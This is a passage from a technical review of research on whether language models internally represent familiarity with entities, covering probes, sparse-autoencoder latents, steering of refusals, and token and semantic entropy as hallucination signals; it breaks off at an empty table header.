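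All the large failures involved cities. The lowest AUROC was 0.637, for a probe trained on cities and tested on athletes in the 7-billion-parameter model. Much of the problem came from the wording, because the prompts about cities began with "What is" and those about people with "Who is". When both used the same wording, probes trained on writers scored at least 0.999 on cities in every model. Probes trained on cities and tested on writers still scored only 0.978 in the smallest model and about 0.82 in the two largest. Brzezinka suggests that the vectors for cities may vary less, so that a probe fitted to them generalizes poorly, but he has not tested this.

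Transfer across domains rules out explanations that apply to only one domain, but it is weaker evidence against explanations that apply to all of them. For example, if the invented athletes, writers and musicians all had slightly implausible surnames, a probe that detected implausible surnames would transfer just as well as one that detected familiarity.

### A harder test

A practical detector also has to handle obscure real entities, which fall between famous names like Lewandowski and invented ones like Lewandowicz. For his twelve-model study, Brzezinka drew a test set from his page-view dataset, with 240 real entities (six from each popularity decile in each of the four domains) and 80 invented ones. He trained the probe on other entities from the dataset, so none of the test names appeared in its training data.

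He reports these results for the largest model in each of four families. Two of the families, Bielik and PLLuM, are adapted to Polish, and the other two, Google's Gemma-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, are general multilingual models.

| Model | Parameters | Probe | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik | 11 billion | 0.934 | 0.746 |
| PLLuM | 12 billion | 0.903 | 0.707 |
| Gemma-4 | 12 billion | 0.871 | 0.657 |
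| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 0.859 | 0.666 |

On the new task, the probe loses some accuracy, but dispersion loses most of its usefulness. For the 11-billion-parameter Bielik model, dispersion had scored at least 0.951 in every domain of the earlier test. A classifier that uses only the letter sequences in the names scores 0.786 on the new task, which is higher than dispersion and lower than the probe in all four models.

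Part of the explanation is the mix of entities. The AUROC for a mixed group is the size-weighted average of the AUROCs for its parts. In the earlier Bielik study, dispersion in the 11-billion-parameter model separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.972, but obscure athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of only 0.806. If a fifth of the real entities in the new test behaved like the famous athletes and the rest like the obscure ones, dispersion would score 0.2 × 0.972 + 0.8 × 0.806 = 0.84. The earlier contrast gave a higher score because it left out the obscure entities, which dispersion separates less well from invented ones.

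The actual score of 0.746 is lower still, perhaps partly because of how Brzezinka chose the settings. In the earlier study, he could pick a different layer for each comparison and count whichever direction worked. In the harder test, he chose one layer, statistic and direction by comparing the most popular tenth of entities with the invented ones, then kept them fixed for all the other entities.

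Fixing the direction could especially hurt dispersion's results if invented names look more familiar to a model than obscure real ones. The earlier results for three of the four Bielik models weakly suggest this. Dispersion separated famous athletes from obscure ones slightly better than from invented ones, as expected if the invented names fell in between. Familiar-sounding first names and surnames might make the invented athletes seem more familiar. The published figures don't establish that this happens, but if it does, some of the separation that raised dispersion's score earlier would lower it here.

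Dispersion reduces thousands of neuron values to one number, so it doesn't record which neurons were active. The probe uses every value and learns a weight for each. If a little-known writer activates different neurons from an invented one, but the same number of them, only the probe can use that difference. This could help explain why the probe does better, although nobody has shown that it is the main reason.

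The probe's own decline may come partly from the labels, which count people and places that are rarely read about as real even if a model has retained nothing about them. An AUROC of 0.934 may therefore understate how well the probe detects familiarity. It could also overstate it, since a classifier can do considerably better than guessing from the letters of the names alone.

None of the models in this comparison is small. Brzezinka's twelve models include a 1.5-billion-parameter Bielik and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, but he reports this test only for the largest model in each family. For models below 4 billion parameters, the evidence that familiarity can be read from the activations still comes mostly from easier contrasts.

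### Other small models

Other researchers have found a similar separation with different models, languages and names. Srinivas and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to activations at the entity point in the Pythia models, using English names and five-fold cross-validation. The AUROC exceeded 0.90 in models with more than 2 billion parameters. It was lower in smaller models, but the probes could partly distinguish the groups even in the smallest ones. The probes worked best on layers just before the middle of each network.

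Unlike the Bielik results, the Pythia results come with counts of how often the names appear in the training text. The Pythia models were also not trained as assistants, so learning to predict text is enough to produce the difference. The main weakness is the measurement at the entity point, where unusual name fragments have the most influence.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, report an even clearer separation in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They used 50 questions about invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 matched questions about real ones. A probe at the prompt point reached an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 of 26 onward, which is 19 percent of the way through the network and close to where the probe levels off in the Bielik models.

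The perfect score is less impressive because the invented names were obviously invented. The length of the vector that the model looks up for the entity's token, before any layer has processed it, was enough to classify 83 percent of the cases correctly, so much of the separation required no computation by the model's layers. In a more informative test that used only real entities, the output of a single attention head in layer 9 separated common entities from obscure ones with an AUROC of 0.993. Galeone and colleagues describe the two groups as matched on surface features. They also studied Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B but report no AUROC for detection in either, so these results don't establish that one-billion-parameter models in general separate the groups equally well.

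Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, tested a more demanding target than familiarity, which was whether a model can recall a particular fact about a film, song, city or football player. In Gemma 2 2B, about half of the 3,669 entities had at least one fact the model could recall and one it couldn't. A fact counted as known if most tokens of the right answer ranked among the model's 500 most likely, and as forgotten if most fell in the least likely 30 percent of its vocabulary. This is a lenient standard for knowledge, and it excludes facts that fall between the two thresholds.

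Tamoyan and colleagues' linear probes, applied at the prompt before the model answered, reached an AUROC of 0.896 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.842 in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia on held-out examples. Accuracy in Gemma leveled off around the fifth layer, much as it did for Galeone and colleagues' invented entities. Tamoyan and colleagues also tested checkpoints of the same Pythia model from different stages of training. The probe did no better than its baseline on the untrained model but improved quickly early in the model's training.

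In the 70-million-parameter Pythia, the AUROC was 0.551, barely better than guessing. Srinivas and colleagues could still distinguish real from invented names in the smallest Pythia models, so familiarity with a name may become readable in smaller models than the ability to recall a particular fact does. The comparison is only suggestive, since the two groups used different questions and measured at different tokens. The smallest model also recalled so few of the facts that about 82 percent of Tamoyan and colleagues' examples had the same label.

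## Are there internal features for unknown entities, and does changing them change the answer?

A probe can distinguish famous names from invented ones even if the model itself doesn't use the difference. Researchers can test more directly whether the model uses it by changing the activations while the model processes a question and checking whether its answer changes. In Gemma 2 2B, Ferrando and colleagues found one internal feature that tends to be active for entities the model can recall facts about and another for entities it can't. When they strengthened the second feature, the chat version of the model declined to answer nearly every question in their test.

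### Sparse autoencoders

Individual neurons are poor candidates for such features because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so several concepts share each neuron. Researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on a model's activations to separate these concepts.

It has two parts. An encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a much longer list of values, and a decoder rebuilds *x* from that list as a sum of directions:

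x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Each unit in the list is a latent. *aⱼ* is the value of latent *j* for the current token, *dⱼ* is a direction that is the same for every token, and *b* is a constant vector. In the type that Ferrando and colleagues used, each latent has a threshold. The encoder replaces any value below the threshold with zero and leaves higher values unchanged. With a threshold of 2, a value of 1.9 becomes 0 and a value of 2.1 stays 2.1.

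Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimize

loss = squared error of the rebuilt vector + λ × number of active latents

where a latent is active if its value is above zero, and λ sets the price of each active latent. An extra latent lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than λ, so most latents stay at zero for any given token. This makes them easier to interpret. If a latent is active on only a few tokens in a thousand, a person can read those passages and often guess what they have in common. The guess is still a human interpretation, since nothing in the loss requires a latent to match a concept.

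Researchers don't need entity labels to train the autoencoders, only to search the latents afterwards for ones that track familiarity. Ferrando and colleagues used autoencoders from Gemma Scope, a public collection covering every layer of the Gemma 2 models.

### Choosing the latents

Ferrando and colleagues ran the base version of Gemma 2 2B, which has no chat training, on prompts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They had already labeled each entity by whether the model could recall its facts. At the entity point in each layer, they recorded which latents were active and gave every latent a separation score:

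score for known entities = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

A latent's score for unknown entities is the fraction of unknown entities it activates on minus the fraction of known ones. For example, a latent that activates on 90 percent of unknown players and 10 percent of known ones would score 0.8.

Such a latent might still be specific to basketball, so Ferrando and colleagues scored each latent separately on the four entity types and ranked it by its lowest score. A latent with scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1 would rank below one that scored 0.4 on every type. They also excluded latents that were active on more than 2 percent of random tokens from the Pile, then kept the top latent for known entities and the top latent for unknown ones.

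The best separation scores rise through the early layers, peak around layer 9 of 26 and then level off. Latents that work for all four types are also concentrated in the middle layers. Linear probes on Gemma 2 2B level off earlier, at about layer 5. The probe experiments used different names and tokens, but some gap is expected anyway because a probe can add up weak evidence from the whole vector, while a high separation score requires a single latent to separate the groups.

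The two latents respond differently to names that are almost the same. The known-entity latent is active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The unknown-entity latent is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Odd spelling could explain the response to "Joordan", but not the responses to the altered titles, which consist of ordinary words. These examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often the latents behave this way.

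The 283 songs released after the models were trained are a better test of how reliable these latents are. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity latent was active on 53 percent of them and the known-entity latent on 6 percent, so at least 41 percent activated neither. A monitor that treated a song as familiar whenever the unknown-entity latent was inactive would misclassify nearly half of these songs.

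Ferrando and colleagues also considered whether the latents respond to surprising tokens, since the last word of a famous title is easier to predict than the last word of an obscure one. On a large sample of web text, they found almost no correlation between either latent's activation and the probability the model gave the token. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each latent is active on only about half a percent of tokens, and a latent that is nearly always zero cannot correlate strongly with something that varies across all tokens. They also found that tokens that activate the unknown-entity latent tend to be somewhat less predictable than average.

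### Steering the chat model

Steering means adding a chosen direction to the residual stream while the model runs:

new vector = x + α dⱼ

The number *α* sets the strength of the steering. Because the autoencoder represents *x* as a sum of directions, adding *α dⱼ* is roughly the same as raising latent *j* by *α*. Researchers can also steer with other directions, such as a probe's weights or the difference between the average activations of two groups.

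Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown entities. They added the unknown-entity latent's direction at the last token of the entity's name and at the tokens that close the user's message. They counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, such as a lack of "access to real-time information". The model declined some of the questions without steering and almost all of them with it, for all four types of entity. To check that the effect was specific to this latent, they also steered with ten random latents at the same layer and strength.

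Raising the known-entity latent had a smaller, opposite effect, reducing refusals slightly. In one example, the unsteered model declined to answer a question about the fictional player Wilson Brown, while the steered model made up an answer.

They also tried removing the unknown-entity direction. They edited every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that it could no longer add anything along that direction:

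new matrix = W − W dᵀd

Here *d* is the latent's direction as a row vector of length one. Refusals fell sharply after this direction was removed. This is better evidence that the model uses the direction than raising the latent, because removal adds no artificial signal. But it removes the direction from every layer and every token, along with any other information that shares it. The random-latent baseline covers only steering, so it doesn't show how much refusals would fall after removing some other direction.

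The directions that the autoencoders learned from the base model also affect refusals in the chat model, which learned to decline questions in later training. Ferrando and colleagues take this as evidence that chat training reused a familiarity mechanism that the base model already had.

The main weakness is the size of the added vector. With *α* between 400 and 550, it is about twice as long as the residual stream vector. If the two are at right angles, the added vector accounts for four fifths of the squared length of their sum. Later layers then receive a vector unlike any that an ordinary prompt is likely to produce.

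Their example of Leo Barnhorst, a 1950s basketball player, shows that the effect can be uneven. Without steering, the model gives his birthplace as Berlin. At a steering strength of 100 the answer is Germany, and at 200 and 300 it is that the model has no access to real-time information, which isn't needed to know a retired player's birthplace. At 400 the answer is that the model could find no information about him. At 500, still within the range used for the main test, the answer describes him as a professional soccer player. From 800 to 1,000 the answers give his name as "Leo Barnhart".

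### Attention and stated certainty

To find out how the latents might affect answers, Ferrando and colleagues first traced how Gemma 2 2B recalls a fact. They used activation patching, which copies an activation from a run with a known entity into a run with an unknown one and measures how far the output shifts toward the known entity's answer. Early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token. Later heads extract facts about the entity and copy them to the end of the prompt. With the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, for example, one head in layer 18 promotes the words "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams.

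These later heads pay more attention to known entities than to unknown ones. When the researchers raised the unknown-entity latent, attention to the name fell, even if the model knew the entity. Raising the known-entity latent increased attention to the name. The researchers averaged these effects over many heads. They used a strength of 100, a quarter or less of what they used to produce refusals, so this result depends less on extreme values. The drop was significantly larger than with nine of ten random latents, and the rise was significantly larger than with all ten.

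This suggests one way familiarity could affect the answer when the model isn't steered. A name the model doesn't recognize would draw less attention, so the heads would copy less information about it to the position where the answer begins. But retrieving fewer facts could lead to a wrong answer as easily as to a refusal, so the attention result doesn't explain why the steered model declines to answer.

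Ferrando and colleagues asked the model questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no." At the start of the answer, the logit for "Yes" tended to be higher than the logit for "No", even for unknown entities. Raising the known-entity latent on questions about unknown entities widened this gap, and raising the unknown-entity latent on questions about known entities shifted the logits toward "No", but the effects were small. The latents that strongly control refusal therefore only weakly affect the model's answers about its own knowledge.

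### A separate latent for uncertainty

A model can give a wrong answer for reasons other than an unfamiliar name, so Ferrando and colleagues also looked for latents that predict errors. They used the chat version of Gemma 2B, an 18-layer model older than Gemma 2 2B, and measured activations in layer 13 after the question but before the answer. They left out questions the model declined to answer, and left out all questions about players because the model declined almost all of them.

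They compared each latent's average value before right and wrong answers, instead of counting how often it was active. They divided the difference by its standard error to get a *t*-statistic, and again ranked latents by their worst result across entity types. The best latent predicted errors in unseen questions with an AUROC of 0.732.

In ordinary web text, this latent responds to passages about missing information, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation" or a patient whose condition the police did not disclose. It may represent a general idea that something is unknown, which the model also applies to the questions it is asked. The latent is closer to epistemic uncertainty than the entity latents are, because it predicts whether the answer is right. Ferrando and colleagues tested it only as a predictor and did not steer with it, so it is unclear whether it affects what the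 model says.

### Replications in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B

Ferrando and colleagues repeated the search in two larger models, Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The best latents were again in the middle layers, but the further tests gave less consistent results. The table shows how often the chosen latents were active on the new songs and how many of the ten random latents had a significantly smaller effect on attention.

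| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New songs that activate the unknown-entity latent | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| New songs that activate the known-entity latent | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| Unknown-entity latent lowers attention more than random latents do | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Known-entity latent raises attention more than random latents do | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

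The top unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 9B barely lowered attention, although the second-best one lowered it more than nine of the ten random latents did. So a latent that separates known from unknown entities well may not have the expected effect on attention.

Steering also had less effect on refusals in both larger models than in Gemma 2 2B. Llama 3.1 8B already declined most questions about unknown entities, so the researchers also tested it on known ones. Raising the unknown-entity latent increased refusals and removing its direction reduced them, but raising the known-entity latent did not reduce them.

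### Steering Gemma-4-12B

Brzezinka tested a simpler kind of steering in his twelve-model study, without an autoencoder. He used Gemma-4-12B because it was the only one of the twelve models that ever declined to answer. From the activations at the prompt point in layer 30, he calculated the average for 42 famous athletes and subtracted the average for 42 obscure and 42 invented ones. He scaled the result to a length of one, which gives a familiarity direction *d*, and added it to the activations *h* while the model generated its answers:

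new vector = h + α × rms(h) × d

The quantity rms(h) is the length of *h* divided by the square root of its 3,840 entries. A strength of −24 therefore adds a vector about 39 percent as long as the activation, and a strength of +8 adds one about 13 percent as long. Per token, this is a much weaker intervention than the one Ferrando and colleagues used, but Brzezinka applied it at every position rather than a few.

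The table shows the share of questions that the model declined when the program always picked the most likely token.

| Athletes | No steering | Toward familiar (+8) | Toward unfamiliar (−24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Obscure | 0.81 | 0.00 | not reported |
| Invented | 0.64 | 0.00 | not reported |

For the obscure and invented athletes together, the refusal rate fell from 0.73 to zero, and the model instead wrote fluent biographies of people it knew nothing about. Between the extremes, the refusal rate changed steadily with the strength of the push, without the reversals seen in the Barnhorst example. Sampling five answers per athlete gave nearly the same results at the extremes, with average refusal rates of 0.98 for the famous athletes and about 0.02 for the others.

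Brzezinka also steered with three random directions of the same length. These never produced a refusal, but they often ruined the text. At the strengths where the familiarity direction had its full effect, every answer with a random direction was empty, repetitive, jumbled or not in Polish. A push of that size is therefore not enough by itself to make the model decline. The test is weak evidence about other meaningful directions, though, because a model producing garbled text cannot recognizably decline a question. A better control would be a direction that leaves the text fluent, such as the difference between athletes and musicians.

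Brzezinka also applied the push throughout the answer, so the result does not isolate the effect of what the model computes about a name before it starts writing. He built the direction from the same athletes he tested it on. To check for overfitting, he recomputed it from some of the athletes and used it to separate the rest. The AUROC was 0.800, compared with 0.802 for the athletes used to build the direction. The direction is therefore not specific to the names it was built from, but he did not test steering on new names. He also tested only athletes, and because he pooled obscure and invented names, the direction could reflect popularity or the look of a name as well as familiarity.

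Among the famous athletes, dispersion in the layer that best separated famous from invented names also predicted refusals, with an AUROC of 0.955. The model tended to decline questions about the famous athletes who seemed least familiar by this measure. Among the obscure and invented athletes, the familiarity signal barely predicted refusals (AUROC about 0.6). Brzezinka therefore tested whether the familiarity direction would have no effect on this group, and found that it controlled their refusals completely. A signal can thus change a model's behavior within a group even when it predicts that behavior poorly.

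Refusals among the unfamiliar athletes were easy to predict from later layers, so Brzezinka extracted a second direction from layer 44, contrasting the unfamiliar athletes the model declined to describe with those it described. This direction was nearly at right angles to the familiarity direction. Pushing against it cut the refusal rate for unfamiliar athletes from 0.73 to 0.36, but pushing toward it raised the rate by only 5 to 7 percentage points. The direction had no effect on famous athletes. Familiarity and the decision to decline therefore seem to be at least partly separate in this model.

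### Does the model use these directions when nobody steers it?

Steering shows that a direction can cause refusals, but not that it causes them on ordinary prompts, because a large change to the activations can affect later layers in ways that natural activations never do. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested whether the two latents that Ferrando and colleagues had chosen in Gemma 2 2B cause refusals on ordinary prompts.

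They reproduced the strong steering effect, then repeated the experiment with values that the latents take on real prompts. They matched each question about an unknown entity with a similar question about a known one. In what they call installation, they copy a latent's value from the unknown entity's prompt into the known entity's prompt and calculate

installation strength = rise in abstention on known entities ÷ natural difference in abstention between unknown and known entities

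Suppose a model declines 70 percent of questions about unknown entities and 10 percent of questions about known ones, a difference of 60 points. If installing the latent's natural value raises the rate for known entities to 16 percent, the strength is 6 ÷ 60 = 0.1. A strength of 1 would mean that installing this value reproduces the whole difference.

Installing either latent's value reproduced only a small fraction of the difference. Abstention rose substantially only when Che and Li pushed the unknown-entity latent beyond its natural range. The model answers more accurately when a question uses an entity's common name than when it uses a rare alias, but copying the known-entity latent's value from the common-name prompt into the alias prompt did not restore the lost accuracy. The method can detect effects, since a separately derived direction for refusing instructions did change behavior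 at natural values.

These results are evidence against either latent acting as a switch for refusal. The model may still use familiarity in some other form, since one latent may capture only part of a signal spread across several directions. Che and Li therefore also tested the full difference between the average activations for known and unknown entities. They measured the effects of both installation (giving the known entity's prompt the unknown entity's value) and removal (giving the unknown entity's prompt the known entity's value). In Llama 3.1 8B, installation had a strong effect and removal a weak one, but in Gemma 2 2B, the other model they tested, removal had the stronger effect and installation did little.

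Redundancy may explain the Llama result. If other parts of the network carry the same information, the model can still decline to answer after the researchers remove one copy. In Gemma, the direction may be necessary for some refusals but not enough to cause them on its own. Neither result fits a single familiarity signal that both causes refusals and is required for them.

Changing the unknown-entity latent gave weak results in Che and Li's experiment, but refusals dropped sharply when Ferrando and colleagues removed the latent's direction. These findings may not conflict, because the experiments differed in scope. Che and Li changed the latent's value at the entity's last token in one layer, while Ferrando and colleagues prevented every layer from writing along the direction at any token. The direction may matter more in later layers or in the tokens after the name, where it could carry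 something other than familiarity, such as a refusal already in progress.

In Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei derived three directions for turning wrong answers into refusals, one from a probe, one from a sparse autoencoder, and one by optimizing directly for this effect. The directions were 50 to 81 degrees apart, yet adding any one of them, at a strength no greater than the activation's length, made most wrong answers open like a refusal. A direction's success is therefore weak evidence that the model itself uses that direction.

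Only about a third of these openings led to refusals. In the rest, the model began with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff" and then answered the question. Kazei got the same one-third rate by forcing the model to start with the opening word, without changing its activations. In this model, steering therefore seems to do little more than change the first word. In Gemma 2 2B, 87 percent of the openings led to refusals when the steering vector was longer than the activation itself, but only 30 to 40 percent did with a shorter vector.

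Pushing the other way turned most of Qwen's refusals into wrong answers and left its correct answers intact. Kazei concludes that the direction controls how an answer opens rather than the knowledge behind it. The direction's connection to unfamiliar entities is also doubtful, because all 147 of Qwen's ordinary refusals in his test concerned events after its training cutoff. Qwen declined none of the questions about obscure older facts, although it got about two thirds of them wrong.

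Counting refusals by stock phrases could therefore overstate the effects of steering if the model uses such a phrase but goes on to answer. This is less of a concern for Gemma-4-12B, because a second language model's labels for 60 answers in Brzezinka's experiment matched his phrase-based labels 95 percent of the time. But that experiment does not yet include tests like Che and Li's. Brzezinka notes that showing that the model ordinarily uses the familiarity signal would require either interventions at the prompt point alone, on new names, or evidence that the signal passes its effect on to the refusal.

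### Tracing the path to an answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model from Anthropic. They found "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default when a user asks a question, and features for known entities and answers that suppress them. The model therefore names a sport for Michael Jordan but apologizes when asked about the unknown Michael Batkin. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, including Gemma 2 2B. They trained a probe on the last layer to predict how often a model's sampled answers would be correct, a quantity called P(IK), the "probability that I know". They then used causal tracing, which meant blanking out the entity's name and restoring the original activations at one location at a time. The probability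 of the right answer and the probe's estimate mostly recovered at the same locations, which suggests that the probe relies on the same processing that retrieves the fact. Lindsey and colleagues found features that influence whether the model answers at all, but the two findings are compatible because the P(IK) probe is an outside measurement that the model need not use. The tracing also left out questions where the right answer had a probability of 5 percent or less, so it provides little evidence about facts that a model lacks entirely.

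To test their account, Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the known-answer features on the question about Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport. But activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make it decline the question about Jordan, and most interventions needed values far above the natural ones. They acknowledge that the features and connections they identified explain only part of the behavior. Their method also relies on a simplified replacement for the model, and gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

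The same features may explain a mistake the model makes without intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several of the known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model declined without any suppression, and none of those features were active. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to trigger an answer even without knowledge of his papers.

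## What do a model's output probabilities and repeated answers reveal?

Probing and steering require access to a model's activations. Its outputs are easier to study because many programs report next-token probabilities and any user can ask the same question repeatedly. If a model lacks the facts about an athlete, it might divide its probability among several sports, or name a different sport each time.

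### From one token to the meaning of an answer

Token entropy measures how spread out a model's probabilities for the next token are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here *pᵢ* is the probability of token *i*. If a model gives "Sweden" 99 percent and "Finland" 1 percent, the entropy is 0.08 bits. An even split between the two gives 1 bit, and eight equally likely tokens give 3 bits. Researchers either average the entropy over all the tokens of an answer or use only the first token. First-token entropy can be computed without generating an answer, so it takes about as little compute as a probe.

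Both entropy measures combine uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. A model that knows who Robert Lewandowski is might still begin with "Robert", "He" or "A", which makes first-token entropy high. Averaging over tokens can also hide uncertainty about facts. Suppose a model gives a 12-token answer about an invented athlete, and the only uncertain token is the one naming the sport, where four sports are equally likely. Entropy is 2 bits at that token but averages only 0.17 bits over the whole answer.

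Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured uncertainty over meanings instead. In its simplest form, the calculation has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. The usual test is whether each answer implies the other, which another language model can judge. For multiple-choice questions, the letter is enough.
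3. Calculate each group's share of the answers.
4. Apply the entropy formula to these shares.

Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gives an example from Qwen2.5-0.5B. Given a multiple-choice question five times, it answered D, A, B, D and C. D has a share of 0.4 and the other letters 0.2 each, so the semantic entropy is

0.4 × 1.32 + 3 × 0.2 × 2.32 = 1.92 bits

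where 1.32 and 2.32 are −log₂ of the two shares. Five identical answers would give 0 bits, and five different ones 2.32.

With five samples, the score can take only seven values, because there are only seven ways to divide five answers into groups by size. The score also tends to be too low, because a small sample misses some of the possible answers. A model that guessed evenly among four options would have a true entropy of 2 bits, but five samples would give 1.46 bits on average.

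Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. It cannot detect an error that a model repeats every time. The score can also be high when the answers are correct. For example, a model asked repeatedly to name a lake in Sweden may give a different correct answer each time.

### Asking a larger model

Semantic entropy excludes uncertainty about wording but does not show whether the remaining uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. In 2024, Ahdritz and colleagues tried to determine this for individual tokens, using a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. They selected tokens for which a smaller model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits and ran the same text through the larger model. They labeled the smaller model's uncertainty epistemic if the larger model's entropy was close to zero, and "aleatoric-like" if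 it was also between 2 and 3 bits.

They then trained linear probes to predict these labels from the smaller model's activations alone. Both classes had the same number of examples, and each token preceding the prediction appeared equally often in both, so the probes could not rely on simple cues such as a preceding period. On Wikipedia text, probes on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA reached an AUROC of 0.94 with a 30-billion-parameter reference model and 0.93 with a 65-billion-parameter one. Probes on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia reached 0.87 with a 12-billion-parameter reference model.

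The smaller model's own entropy barely separated the two kinds of uncertainty, with an AUROC of 0.54 for LLaMA and 0.59 for Pythia, partly because the tokens were deliberately chosen from a narrow band of entropy. The model's activations still helped to tell the two kinds apart within that band.

The evidence is weaker for the small model than for the larger one. When Ahdritz and colleagues retrained Pythia's output layer to imitate the larger model, the entropy of the new predictions reached 0.75, so the probe outperformed it by less. Pythia's probe also fell to 0.67 on code, compared with 0.82 for LLaMA's. All these figures exclude tokens for which the larger model was moderately uncertain. Including them cut the accuracy of a LLaMA probe from 85 percent to about 75.

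Ahdritz and colleagues also devised a test that requires no training. They give the model a completed prompt as a hint, such as "Vänern is the largest lake in Finland", then a marker for the start of a new document, then the original prompt, "Vänern is the largest lake in". A model that lacks the fact should tend to copy "Finland", so its entropy should fall. If the prompt is just "Vänern is", which has many good continuations, a hint should change its entropy less. They try several hints and take the lowest resulting entropy.

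This test reached an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA but only 0.53 to 0.54 in Pythia models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters. Size may not be the reason, because the test depends heavily on the marker between documents, and Ahdritz and colleagues suspect this dependence may be connected to the failure in Pythia. They also trained a model of about 100 million parameters on artificial questions, and it did learn to copy hints only for questions with a fixed answer.

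The larger-model method can mislabel uncertainty about invented entities as aleatoric-like. No model can have learned the freezing point of water on Planet Xylon, so the larger model may be just as uncertain as the smaller one. The method is better suited to people like Leo Barnhorst, whose birthplace a larger model may well have learned.

### Does token entropy disappear in small models?

Mudgal concludes that token entropy is "blind" in small models but that semantic entropy still works. The study covers four models with 360 million to 1 billion parameters on five benchmarks of reading, science and common sense. Mean token entropy was below 0.01 bits in 32 of 35 settings, whether the answers were right or wrong. The settings come from seven pairings of a small model with a larger one, but the pairings use only four small models, so many of the 35 figures repeat the same combination of small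 model and benchmark.

The token figures conflict with the sampled answers. For the question whose five sampled answers were D, A, B, D and C, Mudgal reports a token entropy of 0.000 bits, and attributes such values to every token having a probability above 0.999. If "D" had a probability of 0.999, the chance of getting a different letter in three of five samples would be about one in 100 million. Mudgal's temperature of 0.7 makes that chance even smaller, because temperatures below 1 raise the probability of the most likely token.

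The reported token entropies and the samples cannot describe the same probability distribution. Mudgal interprets the difference as the model being confident about each token but not about which answer is correct. This cannot be right for a one-letter answer, because the token is the answer and the two entropies are the same quantity. In longer answers, any variation in meaning has to come from variation in tokens, so 1.92 bits spread over the study's maximum of 128 tokens would still average 0.015 bits per token. The two measurements may have used different prompts, or the program may have calculated entropy from probabilities that it had already altered.

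Other results also suggest that small models' token probabilities carry some information about whether their answers are right. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, tested a 3-billion-parameter Ministral model. The average log-probability of its answer tokens separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.57 on questions about common misconceptions, 0.63 on academic subjects and 0.70 on medical exam questions. These figures are modest, but the last two are clearly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

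Mudgal's evidence for semantic entropy is indirect. The program sent a question to a larger model when semantic entropy exceeded a threshold, which raised accuracy by up to 50 percentage points. Sending randomly selected questions to a better model would also raise accuracy, but none of the seven approaches Mudgal compares selects questions at random. On one benchmark, the program sent 80 percent of the questions to the larger model. For the 360-million-parameter model, the average gain was 26 points with a strong larger model and 3 points with a weaker one, although the uncertainty signal was the same.

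The samples are also small, at 20 to 50 questions per setting. The same 360-million-parameter model, answering alone, scored 70 percent on a benchmark in one pairing and 40 percent in another, so differences of 10 or 20 points mean little.

In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) provide more direct evidence that repeated answers are informative. They tested the roughly 3-billion-parameter model that Apple offers to app developers. Agreement among five sampled answers separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.749 on trivia and 0.789 on arithmetic word problems. *Second Guess* uses a related signal in models with 2 to 8 billion parameters: whether a model changes its answer when "I don't know" is added to a list of options. Models tended to keep answers they knew and change ones they were unsure of.

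Gemma 3 1B is the exception in Mudgal's study. Its semantic entropy was close to zero on every benchmark even though it answered 35 to 60 percent of the questions wrong, so neither kind of entropy could identify its errors. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines token probabilities from all the sampled answers with measures of their meaning, but still finds consistent, confident errors hard to detect.

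### Famous, obscure and invented athletes

Mudgal's benchmarks do not test knowledge of unfamiliar entities, but Brzezinka measured both kinds of entropy on the Polish athletes. To measure semantic entropy, he had a larger language model group the five sampled answers about each athlete by meaning. The table gives AUROCs for the four Bielik models.

| Parameters | First-token entropy, famous vs. invented | Semantic entropy, famous vs. invented | Semantic entropy, famous vs. obscure |
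|---|---|---|---|
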